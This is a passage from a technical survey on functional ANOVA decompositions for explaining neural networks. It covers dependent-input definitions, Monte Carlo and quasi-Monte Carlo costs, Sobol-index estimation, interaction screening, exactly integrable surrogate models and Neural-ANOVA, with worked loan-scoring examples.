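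Variance shares also need a new definition, because main effects can now be correlated. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) adds each component's variance to its covariances with the other components, then divides by the total variance. It leaves out covariances between components when one's set of inputs contains the other's. For the product at r = 0.5, each main effect gets (0.32 + 0.08)/1.25 = 0.32 and the interaction gets 0.36. The shares always sum to one, but they can be negative, so they can't always be read as portions of the variance. For f = x₁ + 0.3x₂ with r = −0.5, they are 1.08 and −0.08.

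Whether the decomposition exists and is unique depends on how thinly the data cover the space of inputs. Stone assumed a density bounded above and away from zero. Chastaing and colleagues proved existence and uniqueness under a weaker condition. For every division of the inputs into two groups, the joint density must be at least a fixed fraction of what it would be if the groups were independent, so combinations of inputs can be rarer than under independence, but only up to a fixed factor.

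Correlated normal inputs fail even this test. At r = 0.5, the point (3, −3) has about one seven-thousandth of the density it would have under independence, and the ratio falls toward zero farther out. This is why the product example needed its own uniqueness argument. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) describes the decomposition as working well in practice under more general assumptions. Ferrere and colleagues credit Il Idrissi and colleagues (2025) with existence and uniqueness results under mild conditions that rule out degenerate kinds of dependence. Exact copies are degenerate because, if x₁ always equals x₂, an effect can move from one to the other without changing any prediction.

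### An exact basis for categories

Until recently, the definition came without a formula for the components. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives one for inputs that take a finite number of values, and its key step is to divide by probabilities.

In the loan table with dependent inputs, the two common kinds of applicant each make up 0.4 of the population and the two rare kinds 0.1 each. A function of both inputs that equals +1/p in the rare cells and −1/p in the common cells, where p is the cell's probability, has the values +10 and −2.5. Averaging it over low-income applicants multiplies each value by a weight proportional to p, which cancels the 1/p and leaves two equal and opposite terms, so the average is zero. The average is also zero in the other row and in both columns, so the function is a pure interaction.

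We can find its coefficient by adding the scores in the rare cells and subtracting those in the common cells, which cancels the main effects. This gives 30 + 50 − 30 − 90 = −40. The same calculation for the pair's function gives 10 + 10 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 25, so the coefficient is −40/25 = −1.6. The interaction is therefore −16 for the rare kinds of applicant and +4 for the common kinds. Subtracting the interaction leaves an exactly additive function, with a constant of 56, an income effect of 20 points either way and a debt effect of 10. The gap between low and high debt is 20 again, and the applicant with high income and high debt scores 56 + 20 − 10 − 16 = 50.

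For an input with more categories, each basis function compares one category with the last one. Functions for larger groups are products of these comparisons divided by the group's joint probability. There are as many functions as cells in the full table, and their coefficients c solve the linear system

Γc = μ.

Each entry of Γ is the average product of two basis functions, and each entry of μ is the average product of the network's output and one basis function. The solution is unique if every cell has positive probability. Ferrere and colleagues consider the exact calculation practical up to roughly 10,000 cells.

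Larger tables are mostly empty. For these, the method goes through the basis functions from low order to high and keeps one only if the functions already chosen can't reproduce it on the observed data. It stops when it has as many functions as distinct observed inputs, or earlier if the analyst sets a limit.

When some cells are empty, the result depends on the order in which the method tries the functions. One of the paper's tests uses the sign of x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ in data where x₃ always equals x₂. The method gives x₃ no effect because x₂ comes first in the list, even though x₃ appears in the formula with the opposite sign. The paper attributes this to the data rather than the method, which seems right because no data of this kind could separate the two inputs. But readers of such an explanation need to know that an input reported to have no effect may only have been listed after another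 input that carries the same information.

The paper claims hierarchical orthogonality for any pattern of observed cells, but empty cells can break it, because the cancellation of +1 and −1 needs both cells to be occupied. In the paper's own example with three occupied cells out of four, the pair's function averages 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 instead of 0. The method discards that function in this example because main effects already span every function on the occupied cells. In a large sparse table it may keep similar functions, so the interactions it reports need not be pure. The single-input functions do average to zero.

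The most ambitious test used a network trained on MNIST digits with every pixel turned black or white. Ferrere and colleagues decomposed the network's predicted probability that an image shows a 3. They removed pixels that never change and looked for interactions only among neighbouring pixels. The 674 functions of single pixels took 10 seconds and reproduced 54% of the variance over the 60,000 images, while 10,000 functions took 15 minutes and reproduced 86%. To show the effects as a picture, they gave each pixel one score, dividing joint effects equally among the pixels involved. For an image of an 8, the pixels on the left that close its loops lowered the probability of a 3, as they should.

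Unlike Hoyt and Owen's calculation, this one evaluates the network only on real digits. The 86% somewhat overstates how good the fit is, because even 10,000 functions unrelated to the network would be expected to fit about a sixth of the variance of 60,000 values. With one independent function per distinct image, the fit is perfect whatever the network does.

### Continuous inputs

Ferrere and colleagues' *Generalized Functional ANOVA* extends the construction to continuous inputs between −1 and 1. It replaces the comparisons between categories with Legendre polynomials, which all integrate to zero over this range except for the constant one. The basis functions for a group S are products of Legendre polynomials in the inputs of S, divided by the joint density of those inputs. Averaging over the real distribution again multiplies by the density, which cancels the division.

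Infinitely many functions are now needed, so they must do more than reproduce any f. The paper proves that they form a Riesz basis, which means that every f with finite variance has exactly one set of coefficients, and that the mean square of f lies between two fixed positive multiples of the sum of the squared coefficients. A small change in the network's output therefore can't require a huge change in its components. The proof relies on Stone's assumption about the density, and the stability can weaken as the density approaches zero anywhere. Impossible combinations, such as pregnant men, violate the assumption.

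The estimator needs only a sample of inputs and the network's outputs for them:

1. Rescale each input and squeeze it into the range from −1 to 1.
2. Estimate the densities of single inputs and, if required, of pairs. Replace values below a small threshold, usually 0.01, by the threshold to avoid dividing by almost nothing.
3. Compute the basis functions up to a chosen order and polynomial degree at every sample point.
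4. Select a subset of these functions with a standard procedure for sparse regression, and fit their coefficients by least squares.

On six public datasets, this took less than six seconds for each neural network, and components of at most two inputs reproduced most of the variance. The paper also reports the correlation between each sizeable pair component and the main effects of its own inputs, which should be zero. The worst value was 0.088 for a network that predicts bike rentals and 0.007 for one that predicts the stability of a power grid. Some other networks have a value of 0.00 only because the analysis stopped at main effects, leaving no pairs to check. For those networks, the main effects are the best additive fit, which may differ from the main effects of the full decomposition, as with x₂x₃ above.

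Ferrere and colleagues also tested three correlated normal inputs, squeezed into the required range, which violate the density assumption. With 10,000 samples and correlations of 0.5, the estimated main effects still followed the true ones closely. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one function with moderate dependence. The paper gives no error bounds for the estimator and does not show how errors in the estimated densities affect the components.

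## Why the integrals cost so much

The amount of computation depends on how many components the decomposition has and how hard each one is to compute. A network with K = 20 inputs has 2^K components, a little over a million, including K(K − 1)/2 = 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Even the simplest components are hard to compute, since a main effect needs an average over the other 19 inputs and a pair needs one over the other 18. The components that are easiest to plot therefore need the integrals with the most dimensions.

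### The price of one average

The obvious way to compute an integral is to lay a grid over the inputs and average the network's outputs at the grid points. With 10 points per axis, a network with 10 inputs needs 10^10 evaluations. At a million evaluations per second, that takes nearly three hours, and the same outputs can be used to compute all 1,024 components. With 20 inputs, the grid would take about three million years.

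A grid remains impractical in high dimensions even with a more accurate integration rule on each axis. Simpson's rule, which fits parabolas through neighbouring points, cuts the error by a factor of 16 when the number of points doubles, if the function is smooth. In ten dimensions, getting that same reduction by doubling the points on every axis takes 1,024 times as many evaluations.

Plain Monte Carlo, which uses no structure, does better here. It draws n points at random from the reference distribution and averages the network's outputs. The typical error is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the output, so 1,024 times as many evaluations cut the error by a factor of 32. The number of inputs doesn't appear in this formula, so an error of 1% of σ takes about 10,000 evaluations whether the network has 5 inputs or 500. An error of 0.1% of σ takes about a million.

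That is the computation needed for a single number, but a component is a whole function. To draw a main effect, the analyst fixes the input at perhaps 20 values and computes an average at each one. A pair of inputs needs a 20-by-20 grid of averages. Each average might use 1,000 background rows, which are draws from the reference distribution that supply values for the other inputs.

| Components of a network with 20 inputs | Calculation | Evaluations |
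| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 main effects | 20 × 20 × 1,000 | 400,000 |
| 190 pairs | 190 × 400 × 1,000 | 76 million |
| 1,140 triples | 1,140 × 8,000 × 1,000 | 9.1 billion |

How long 76 million evaluations take depends on the network. At a million evaluations per second, the pairs take 76 seconds, but at a hundredth of a second per evaluation they take almost nine days. And 1,000 rows is a small sample, which leaves an error of about 3% of σ in each average.

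### Small interactions drown first

An interaction is a difference of averages, so the averages largely cancel but their errors accumulate. In the loan table, the interaction for high income and high debt was 50 − 70 − 40 + 50 = −10. Suppose the bank's network had further inputs, and an analyst estimated each of these four averages from a separate random sample with a typical error of 1 point. The squares of independent errors add up, so the interaction has a typical error of √4 = 2 points. That is 20% of the interaction's size, compared with an error of 1.4% for the average of 70. A three-way interaction combines eight averages, which raises the typical error to 2.8 points.

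This noise can easily look like real interactions. For example, a network that simply adds up 20 equally strong inputs has no interactions. Fixing one input leaves 95% of the variance, and fixing two leaves 90%. If we estimate every average from a separate sample of 1,000 rows, each pair gets a spurious interaction variance of (0.9 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 1)/1,000, or 0.38% of the total. Over all 190 pairs, this adds up to 72%.

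A remedy that takes little computation is to use the same 1,000 rows for every cell of the grid and to calculate the single-input averages from that grid too. The subtraction then happens within each row, so every component that doesn't involve both inputs cancels exactly. In the additive network, all the spurious interactions disappear. In other networks, the remaining sampling error comes from interactions that involve the pair and at least one other input.

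### Better-placed points

Random points clump and leave gaps, so quasi-Monte Carlo instead uses points designed to cover the input range as evenly as possible. According to Owen's *Monte Carlo Book* (2019), the error with n points can then shrink almost as fast as 1/n, which plain Monte Carlo would need about n² points to match.

The guarantee rests on a measure of unevenness that shrinks like (log n)^K/n, where K is the number of inputs. With 10,000 points, this expression is about 6.6 for five inputs and about 440,000 for ten. The measure can never exceed 1, so the bound is useless at this sample size. In practice the method often does much better than the bound, and one famous success was a set of financial integrals with hundreds of dimensions. According to Owen, the method works best on a function of many inputs that is close to a sum of functions of a few inputs each. Functional ANOVA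 also explains networks of this kind well.

The gain is hard to know in advance. Owen (2017), in *A randomized Halton algorithm in R*, reports problems where randomised versions of such points were several thousand times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo, and others where they hardly helped. Owen (2025), in *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo*, explains that it is also harder to tell how accurate a result is. An analyst can randomise the points several times and compare the answers, but if the total number of points is fixed, each run gets fewer of them. The points also work best in complete sets, whose sizes are often powers of 2, so 65,536 points can give a better answer than 100,000.

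Limmer and colleagues, citing Owen, write that quasi-Monte Carlo can require at least 10,000 evaluations for a five-dimensional integral. The number needed depends on the function and the required accuracy, so 10,000 can't be a general minimum. Even plain Monte Carlo has a typical error of about 1% of σ with 10,000 points in any dimension. The figure makes more sense as a rough estimate for high accuracy. Limmer and colleagues contrast it with the 32 evaluations needed by a network trained to represent an antiderivative, so the size of the network's advantage also depends on the required accuracy.

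Sparse grids, based on work by Smolyak in 1963, instead use fewer points than a full grid. They combine rules of different fineness, so that a fine rule for one input goes with coarse rules for the others. Zivanovic, in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Interpretation of Black Box Functions*, illustrates the reduction with polynomials. A full grid that handles 1, x and x² on each of two axes also handles all nine of their products. Three of these, x₁²x₂, x₁x₂² and x₁²x₂², have a total degree above two, and a sparse grid ignores them. With ten inputs, only 66 of the 59,049 products have a total degree of two or less. The ignored terms must be small, which requires a smooth function, and the kinks of rectified linear units make a network less smooth.

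Zivanovic applied these ideas to a small, smooth network that predicts computer performance from six inputs. He wrote the network as a weighted sum of 1,145 products of Legendre polynomials, enough for every component up to order three. Each weight is an integral of the network's output times one product, so the same network evaluations can be reused for every weight, and no component needs its own grid of averages. The polynomials introduce a further approximation, because they make a component too smooth if its shape is sharper than they can represent.

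He also tried tensor trains, which approximate a function by a product of matrices that each depend on one input. With 11 points per axis, the tensor train needed 33,638 evaluations, compared with about 1.8 million for the full grid. With 3 points per axis, it needed 1,710, more than the full grid's 729, so the method saves evaluations only when the grid is fine.

### Variance shares without the curves

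An analyst who only wants to know how much each input matters can find out without computing the component functions. The usual method, pick-freeze, evaluates the network at a random row, then redraws every input outside a chosen group S and evaluates it again. The covariance of the two outputs equals the summed variance of all components that depend only on inputs in S. This is because those components have the same value in both evaluations, and any product involving a component with a redrawn input averages to zero.

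The loan table shows this with income held fixed. For a low-income applicant, both scores are 30, which is 20 below the mean, so the product of the two deviations is 400. For a high-income applicant, each score is independently 90 or 50, so each deviation averages 20 and their product again averages 400. The covariance is therefore 400, which equals the variance of the income effect found earlier.

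A well-chosen design gets the main-effect share and the total share of all K inputs from N(K + 2) evaluations. It takes two independent samples, A and B, of N rows each, and for each input makes a copy of A with that input's column replaced by the one from B. The copy shares only that input with B, which gives the main effect, and differs from A only in that input, which gives the total share. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) notes that this takes far less computation than a double loop, which computes a separate average at each of many fixed values. For 20 inputs and N = 10,000, the design needs 220,000 evaluations.

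Interactions take more model evaluations to estimate than main effects. *Fast pick-freeze estimation of Sobol' sensitivity maps using basis expansions* (2024) calculates an interaction's share by combining estimates for several groups of inputs. For a pair, this means freezing both inputs and subtracting their two main-effect shares from the result. Each pair needs another sample of hybrid rows. Doing this for every group of inputs takes 2^K × N evaluations, according to *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025). With 20 inputs and N = 10,000, that is about 10^10 evaluations.

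Small shares are also the hardest to measure. The sampling error of a covariance doesn't shrink with the covariance, and for N = 10,000 it is typically around 0.01 of the total variance. An interaction with a share of 0.005 can't be distinguished from zero at that sample size, and its estimate may well be negative. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) recommends an estimator by Owen for shares below about 0.1, which uses four sets of input rows instead of two.

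Even a perfect estimate would leave out most of what an explanation needs. For the Ishigami function, pick-freeze can estimate how strongly x₁ and x₃ interact, but it can't show that the direction of x₃'s effect depends on x₁.

### Screening out interactions

The other way to save work is to compute fewer components. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *META-ANOVA*, use slopes to decide which interactions to drop. If the slope of the output with respect to one input doesn't depend on the other inputs, that input is in no interaction. For a larger group S, they use the mixed partial derivative, obtained by differentiating the output once with respect to each input in S. If this derivative doesn't depend on the inputs outside S, no larger interaction contains S.

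The score of a group of inputs S is the variance of the derivative with respect to the inputs in S, taken over the inputs outside S and averaged over those in S. In the Ishigami function, the slope in x₂ is 14 sin x₂ cos x₂, which involves no other input. The score of x₂ is therefore zero, which rules out the pairs x₁x₂ and x₂x₃ and the triple. The method works up from smaller groups to larger ones and considers a triple only if all three of its pairs have passed. By default, a group must score at least 10% of the highest score among groups of the same size to pass.

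The method approximates derivatives by differences between outputs at nearby points, so it also works for models with kinks or jumps, but it magnifies small irregularities in the outputs. With inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the default step of 0.1, the method estimates the derivative for a pair of inputs by adding and subtracting four outputs, then dividing by 0.01. Irregularities of 0.001 in the outputs can change the result by as much as 0.4, and the problem grows with each input added to the pair.

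Screening can greatly reduce the computation. One of the paper's datasets describes 1,000 German loan applicants by 61 inputs, which gives 559,736 components up to order four, and screening left 115. Choi and colleagues then trained a small neural network for each remaining component, so that the sum of the networks imitates the original model. Up to order two, screening and training together took 204 seconds, compared with 2,361 seconds for training all 1,891 components. Without screening, their hardware could not handle even order three. A separate test on the same data kept 217 components at the default threshold, so the dataset alone does not determine how many remain.

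Most of this saving comes from training fewer components. Screening still uses many evaluations, because the score of a group S combines every row's values for the inputs in S with every row's values for the other inputs. With 1,000 rows and 20 inputs, scoring the single inputs alone takes 20 × 2 × 1,000² = 40 million evaluations, about half as many as mapping all the pairs directly. An analyst can reduce this number by using fewer rows, but the scores will be noisier.

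Screening also can't identify which inputs interact with each other, because an input's score shows only whether it interacts with anything. The method therefore keeps every pair in which both inputs pass. If 20 inputs interacted only in ten separate pairs, the method would keep all 190 possible pairs, although the interaction would be zero for 180 of them. The default threshold removed none of the 28 pairs on California house prices, which has 8 inputs, and none of the 120 pairs on a letter-recognition dataset.

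Choi and colleagues rank the pairs by the variance of their fitted components to separate those that really interact from the rest. On ten artificial functions, an interacting pair ranked above a non-interacting one 92% of the time on average. Two methods that look for interactions in a neural network's weights reached 95% and 96%, but they work only on neural networks.

Screening sometimes leaves too many pairs. On a dataset of online news articles with 58 inputs, Choi and colleagues capped the number of pairs at 300 to keep training manageable, and the method reached that cap at every threshold from 10% to 40%. Some of the pairs discarded because of the cap may have been real interactions.

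## Surrogate models whose integrals have exact formulas

A surrogate whose integrals have known formulas replaces most of these network evaluations with algebra. The analyst still evaluates the network at a sample of inputs to fit the surrogate, but the formulas then give the surrogate's components, even small ones, without sampling error. The remaining error comes from differences between the surrogate and the network.

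Engineers use surrogates because a single simulator run can take hours. According to Le Gratiet, Marelli and Sudret (2016), in *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis*, estimating variance shares by Monte Carlo typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of runs. A trained network usually runs much faster than a simulator, so an analyst can use far more points to fit the surrogate and can check it on new ones. The analyst should draw both sets from the reference distribution, because the averages are taken over it.

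### Trees add up boxes

A regression tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single input, and returns a constant at the end of each path. Each constant therefore applies to a box in the input space.

Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, used these boxes to compute averages exactly. To find m_S(x_S), take every box that is compatible with x_S and add up

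constant of the box × probability that the remaining inputs fall inside the box.

If the inputs are independent, this probability is a product with one factor per input. A tree can reproduce the loan table with three boxes: 30 for low income, 90 for high income with low debt, and 50 for high income with high debt. The average for low debt is ½ × 30 + ½ × 90 = 60, as before. The time to compute one average grows in proportion to the number of boxes.

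Hutter and colleagues studied which settings of a learning algorithm affect its performance. In one test, they knew how a text-analysis algorithm performed under all 288 combinations of three settings, and fitted a random forest to 100 of them. The forest's main effects closely followed the true ones. One setting, the batch size, accounted for 65% of the variance, and its interaction with a second setting for another 18%. Pairwise interactions took much longer to compute than main effects. On one benchmark for a solver with 76 settings, the main effects took 143 seconds and the pairwise interactions nearly six hours on 2014 hardware.

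This method averages the individual trees' shares, and the result can differ from the forest's shares. Suppose two trees each have an interaction with a 10% share, and these interactions cancel when the trees are averaged. The forest then has no such interaction, but the method still reports a 10% share.

A tree can also contain interactions that are absent from the function it approximates. Take f = x₁ + x₂, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, and a tree that splits x₁ at ½ and then splits x₂ at ½ only where x₁ is large. The best constants for its three boxes are 0.75, 1 and 1.5. Because x₂ matters only when x₁ is large, a sixth of the tree's variance is interaction, although f has none. More boxes reduce the problem, but slowly. A grid with ten intervals per input misses 1% of the variance of such a sum. This grid has 100 boxes for two inputs and 10 billion for ten.

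Park, Kong and Kim (2025), in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model*, avoid the integrals by building trees that are already pure components. Each tree is a product of factors, one for each input in its group. The factor is 1 below the split and −p/(1 − p) above it, where p is the proportion of the data below the split. If three quarters of applicants have debts below the split, the factor is 1 for them and −3 for the rest, so its average is zero. Each component is the sum of the trees for its group. An additive function needs no interaction trees, so this construction need not create the kind of false interaction found above. Park and colleagues fit their trees to data, but the same trees could be fitted to a network's outputs.

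### Polynomials give sums of squares

Trees approximate a smooth slope by steps, whereas polynomials can follow it directly. The family that makes the integrals easy consists of orthonormal polynomials, which have a mean square of 1 and are uncorrelated with each other under the reference distribution. For an input that is uniform between −1 and 1, they are rescaled Legendre polynomials:

ψ₀ = 1, ψ₁ = √3 x, ψ₂ = √5 (3x² − 1)/2, and so on.

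All except ψ₀ average to zero. With several independent inputs, the products of these functions are also orthonormal, so a surrogate can be written as

g(x) = Σ_α c_α Ψ_α(x),

where α lists the degree of each input and Ψ_α is the corresponding product. A product that involves exactly the inputs in S belongs to the component g_S. The component is the sum of all such terms, and its variance is the sum of their squared coefficients. Sudret (2008), in *Global sensitivity analysis using polynomial chaos expansions*, used this to compute Sobol' indices directly from the coefficients. "Polynomial chaos" is the engineering name for such an expansion and has nothing to do with chaotic systems.

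Suppose the fitted surrogate is

g = 1 + x₁ + 3x₂² + 3x₁x₂².

Since x₂² averages ⅓, the last term contributes x₁ to the main effect of x₁. In orthonormal form, the surrogate has a constant of 2 and three other terms:

| Inputs | Component | Coefficient | Squared | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 2x₁ | 2/√3 | 1.333 | 5/9 |
| x₂ | 3x₂² − 1 | 2/√5 | 0.800 | 3/9 |
| x₁, x₂ | x₁(3x₂² − 1) | 2/√15 | 0.267 | 1/9 |

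The total variance is 2.4, and no numerical integration was needed to find it.

The coefficients usually come from least squares, which minimises the average squared difference between g and the network at the sample points. With K inputs and a maximum total degree of p, there are (K + p)!/(K! p!) coefficients. That is 286 for 10 inputs and degree 3, and 53,130 for 20 inputs and degree 5. Le Gratiet and colleagues recommend two to three evaluations per coefficient. For a fast network, 150,000 evaluations may be feasible, but solving for 53,130 coefficients at once involves a matrix with 2.8 billion entries. Most coefficients are often negligible, so sparse methods select a small subset and fit only those.

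The error at the fitting points is a poor measure of a surrogate's quality, because a surrogate with as many coefficients as points can match every point and still be wrong everywhere else. One remedy is to leave out each point in turn, refit the surrogate to the rest, and predict the omitted point. Le Gratiet and colleagues give a shortcut that gets these prediction errors from a single fit to all the points. It divides the error at point i by 1 − h_i, where h_i measures how strongly the fit at that point depends on the point's own output. With two points per coefficient, h_i averages ½, so a typical error doubles. For a network, it is simpler to test the surrogate on new points.

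Polynomials approximate smooth outputs better than non-smooth ones. With x uniform between −1 and 1, a degree-2 polynomial misses 0.17% of the variance of eˣ but 6.25% of the variance of |x|, which has a kink. A degree-4 polynomial still misses 1.6% for |x|. *Polynomial chaos expansion for sensitivity analysis* (2009) reported very fast convergence for smooth outputs but difficulties with non-smooth ones, and put the practical limit at about 10 to 20 inputs. That limit predates much of the work on sparse methods, but kinks are still a problem for networks with rectified linear units.

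### Waves instead of powers

Fourier surrogates use sine and cosine waves in place of polynomials. Limmer and colleagues list them, along with random forests, as surrogates whose decomposition can be calculated analytically. For an input between 0 and 1, the functions √2 cos(2πkx) and √2 sin(2πkx), with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, average to zero and are orthonormal, so the coefficients can be grouped and their squares summed just as for polynomials.

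The two bases suit different functions, and the Ishigami function contains examples of both. Its term 7 sin²x₂ equals 3.5 − 3.5 cos 2x₂, which is a constant plus a single wave, but no polynomial reproduces it exactly. Its factor x₃⁴ is a polynomial of degree 4, but the first three waves capture only 97% of its variance.

Full waves have the same value at both ends of the range, so they poorly fit an effect that keeps rising. The first ten frequencies miss 5.8% of the variance of a straight line. Half-waves, √2 cos(πkx), can end at a different height from where they began, and the first alone captures 98.6% of the line's variance. A bad Fourier fit may therefore only mean that the analyst chose the wrong kind of wave.

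### Gaussian processes average a kernel

A Gaussian process predicts the output at a new input from its similarity to the n fitting points:

g(x) = Σ_i w_i k(x, x⁽ⁱ⁾).

The kernel k measures similarity, and the fit determines the weights w_i. Hutter and colleagues note that certain kernels can be averaged exactly. If k is a product of one factor per input, its average over several independent inputs is a product of one-dimensional averages.

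An ANOVA kernel also separates the components. It has the form

k(x, y) = Π_j (1 + k_j(x_j, y_j)),

where each k_j averages to zero over x_j. For two inputs, multiplying this out gives 1 + k₁ + k₂ + k₁k₂, which has one term for each component. The component for any group S is therefore

g_S(x_S) = Σ_i w_i Π_{j∈S} k_j(x_j, x_j⁽ⁱ⁾).

An ordinary one-dimensional kernel c(x, y) can be turned into a suitable k_j by subtracting A(x)A(y)/B, where A(x) is the average of c(x, y) over y and B is the average of A. The resulting kernel averages to zero over either variable.

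A Gaussian process also describes a range of functions consistent with the fitting points, and Le Gratiet and colleagues use this to put confidence intervals on variance shares. These intervals can be too narrow if the kernel assumes more smoothness than the network has. The exact fit is slow for large samples because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of points.

### What each family gets wrong

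The families fail in different ways, and their failures affect the components differently.

| Family | Poor at representing | Likely effect on the components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary trees | Steady slopes, slanted boundaries | Steps and false interactions |
| Polynomials | Kinks and jumps | Ripples, and large errors near the ends of the range |
| Full-wave Fourier | Different values at the two ends of a range | Ripples near the ends |
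| Gaussian processes with smooth kernels | Sudden changes | Rounded corners and blurred jumps |

If a network's yes-or-no decision changes at one value of one input, a tree reproduces it with a single split, while a polynomial of degree 5 misses about 10% of the variance when that value is in the middle of the input's range. But if the decision depends on whether x₁ + x₂ exceeds a threshold, the boundary is slanted, and a tree can only approximate it with a staircase of splits.

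### Learning the basis functions

Corona Guevara and Hu (2026), in *Structured Neural Chaos*, keep the sums of squares but use small neural networks to represent the basis functions. They designed the method for simulators whose output varies over space or time, such as the bending of a beam along its length. Each component is a sum of products. One factor depends on the location t and the other on the uncertain inputs:

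g_S(t, x_S) = Σ_k Φ_{S,k}(t) Ψ_{S,k}(x_S).

The functions Ψ are orthonormal, so the variance of the component at location t is the sum of the squares Φ_{S,k}(t)².

The method builds these products one at a time, first for single inputs and then for pairs:

1. Find the product that best fits the part of the output not yet explained, by adjusting Φ and Ψ in turn.
2. After each adjustment, remove from Ψ everything that belongs to other components, so that it averages to zero over each of its inputs.
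3. Keep the product if it reduces the remaining squared error by more than a chosen fraction. Otherwise stop adding products for that component.
4. Train small networks to reproduce the resulting values of Φ and Ψ.

In tests on five differential equations with 2 to 13 uncertain inputs, the main-effect shares had relative errors of 0.08% to 1.1%, measured against large Monte Carlo runs. For the beam, which had seven uncertain inputs, Corona Guevara and Hu also fitted a degree-7 polynomial to the same 4,096 simulations. Both methods estimated the mean and variance well, but the neural surrogate gave more accurate shares near the ends of the beam, where the variance is small.

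For the beam, a threshold of 10% in step 3 was too strict. The method dropped terms that mattered and underestimated the total variance. Each share is a variance divided by that total, so the share of the first input came out too large.

The networks add less flexibility than the method's name suggests, because the values of Ψ they learn in step 4 come from the cubic polynomials used in step 2. The advantage over ordinary polynomials therefore probably comes from Φ, the part that depends on location. If the network being explained has a single output, there is no location, and the method amounts to fitting cubic polynomials to one component after another. The method could be more useful for a network that predicts a whole curve, but Corona Guevara and Hu did not test it on a trained network.

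### From the surrogate's error to a component's error

For any of these families, the surrogate's overall error limits the error of every component. Let e = f − g be the difference between the network and the surrogate. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so the components of e are e_S = f_S − g_S. With independent inputs, the components of e are orthogonal to each other, just like those of f. Their mean squares therefore add up:

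average of (f − g)² = Σ_S average of (f_S − g_S)².

No term on the right can be negative, so no component has a larger mean-square error than the whole surrogate. This also follows from Corona Guevara and Hu's description of each component as an orthogonal projection, because a projection never makes a function larger. For example, the three-box tree for x₁ + x₂ misses 44% of the variance, and its false interaction accounts for 9 of those 44 percentage points.

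The inequality is weak for small components. Suppose a surrogate misses 5% of the network's variance, and the network has an interaction with a 2% share. The surrogate could leave out this interaction entirely, or show another 2% interaction that the network doesn't have.

More generally, the square roots of a component's true share and of its share in the surrogate differ by at most the square root of the missing fraction. Here both shares are fractions of the network's variance. In the worst case, this gives the following ranges for the true share:

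| Share in the surrogate | 5% of variance missed | 1% missed | 0.1% missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0–13.3% | 0.2–5.8% | 1.2–3.0% |
| 10% | 0.9–29.1% | 4.7–17.3% | 8.1–12.1% |
| 50% | 23.4–86.6% | 36.9–65.1% | 45.6–54.6% |

These ranges assume that the whole error falls on one component, which is unlikely when there are many. The ranges are also narrower for polynomial and Fourier surrogates with exact coefficients. Such a surrogate can omit part of a component but can't add to it, so a displayed share of 2% would mean a true share between 2% and 7%. This holds only approximately when the coefficients are estimated from a finite sample.

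An analyst can measure the surrogate's error on one small component directly by applying pick-freeze to the difference f − g, since both models can be evaluated at any input. When the surrogate misses 5% of the network's variance, the sampling error is typically a twentieth of what it would be for the network itself. With 10,000 rows, it would fall from about 1% of the network's variance to about 0.05%, which is small enough to check an interaction that accounts for 2%.

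The guarantee does not hold for dependent inputs. Suppose two standard normal inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and the surrogate's error is x₁ − x₂. The variance of this error is only 0.2, because the two terms nearly cancel. But the main effects of the error are x₁ and −x₂, each with a variance of 1, so the mean-square error of each main effect is five times that of the whole surrogate. A surrogate can therefore predict very well on real data and still have the wrong main effects.

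Even with independent inputs, the guarantee limits only the average error, so the error for a particular input can be much larger. The loan scores have a variance of 600, so a surrogate that misses 5% of it has a mean-square error of 30. The error could be about 5.5 points for every applicant, or, in a large population, zero for 99% of applicants and about 55 points for the other 1%. The mean-square error guarantees only that at most 30% of applicants have an error of 10 points or more.

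For a refused applicant, one can at least compare the two models' scores. A large gap means the surrogate's explanation is unreliable for this person, but agreement doesn't prove the explanation is right, because errors in the components can cancel. For example, the applicant with high income and high debt scores 50 + 20 − 10 − 10 = 50. A surrogate that splits the score as 50 + 20 − 20 + 0 predicts it perfectly but attributes the whole 20-point loss to debt, although half of it is due to the interaction.

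## Neural-ANOVA: training a network through its derivative

The surrogates in the previous section can be integrated exactly because their building blocks are simple. A network with several layers generally has no exact formula for its integrals, but a computer can differentiate it easily. Neural-ANOVA, which Limmer and colleagues proposed in 2024 and revised in July 2025, therefore trains a network N so that a derivative of N fits the data. The derivative makes the predictions, and evaluating N gives the derivative's integrals.

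### Fitting an antiderivative

The idea comes from computer graphics. Some programs store a three-dimensional scene as a neural network and compute each pixel by integrating along a line of sight, which takes hundreds of evaluations of the network. *AutoInt* (Lindell, Martel and Wetzstein, 2020) replaced most of these evaluations with a technique called automatic integration.

Take a network with one input and one hidden layer,

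N(x) = Σ_i a_i φ(w_i x + b_i),

where φ is the activation function, a fixed curve that lets the network represent more than straight lines. Its derivative is

N′(x) = Σ_i a_i w_i φ′(w_i x + b_i).

Both formulas use the same coefficients a, w and b. Training adjusts them until N′ matches the function to be integrated. Putting the trained coefficients into the first formula gives an antiderivative of N′, so the integral of N′ between any two limits is N(upper) − N(lower). Deeper networks have longer formulas for the derivative, but these add no new coefficients.

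High-income applicants in the loan example scored 90 − 40x₂. After perfect training, N would be 90x₂ − 20x₂² plus some constant, so N(1) − N(0) would equal 70, the average found earlier.

Automatic integration made rendering more than ten times faster, but the images got worse. Some of the loss in quality came from cutting each line of sight into sections, an approximation unrelated to the network. In a test on one scene, Lindell and colleagues avoided this approximation and compared a derivative network with an ordinary one, using 128 samples per ray for both. The derivative network scored 27.95 decibels and the ordinary one 30.68, so the derivative network's mean-square error was nearly twice as large. Lindell and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to the structure of the derivative network, whose many branches have to share coefficients.

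### The two-input case

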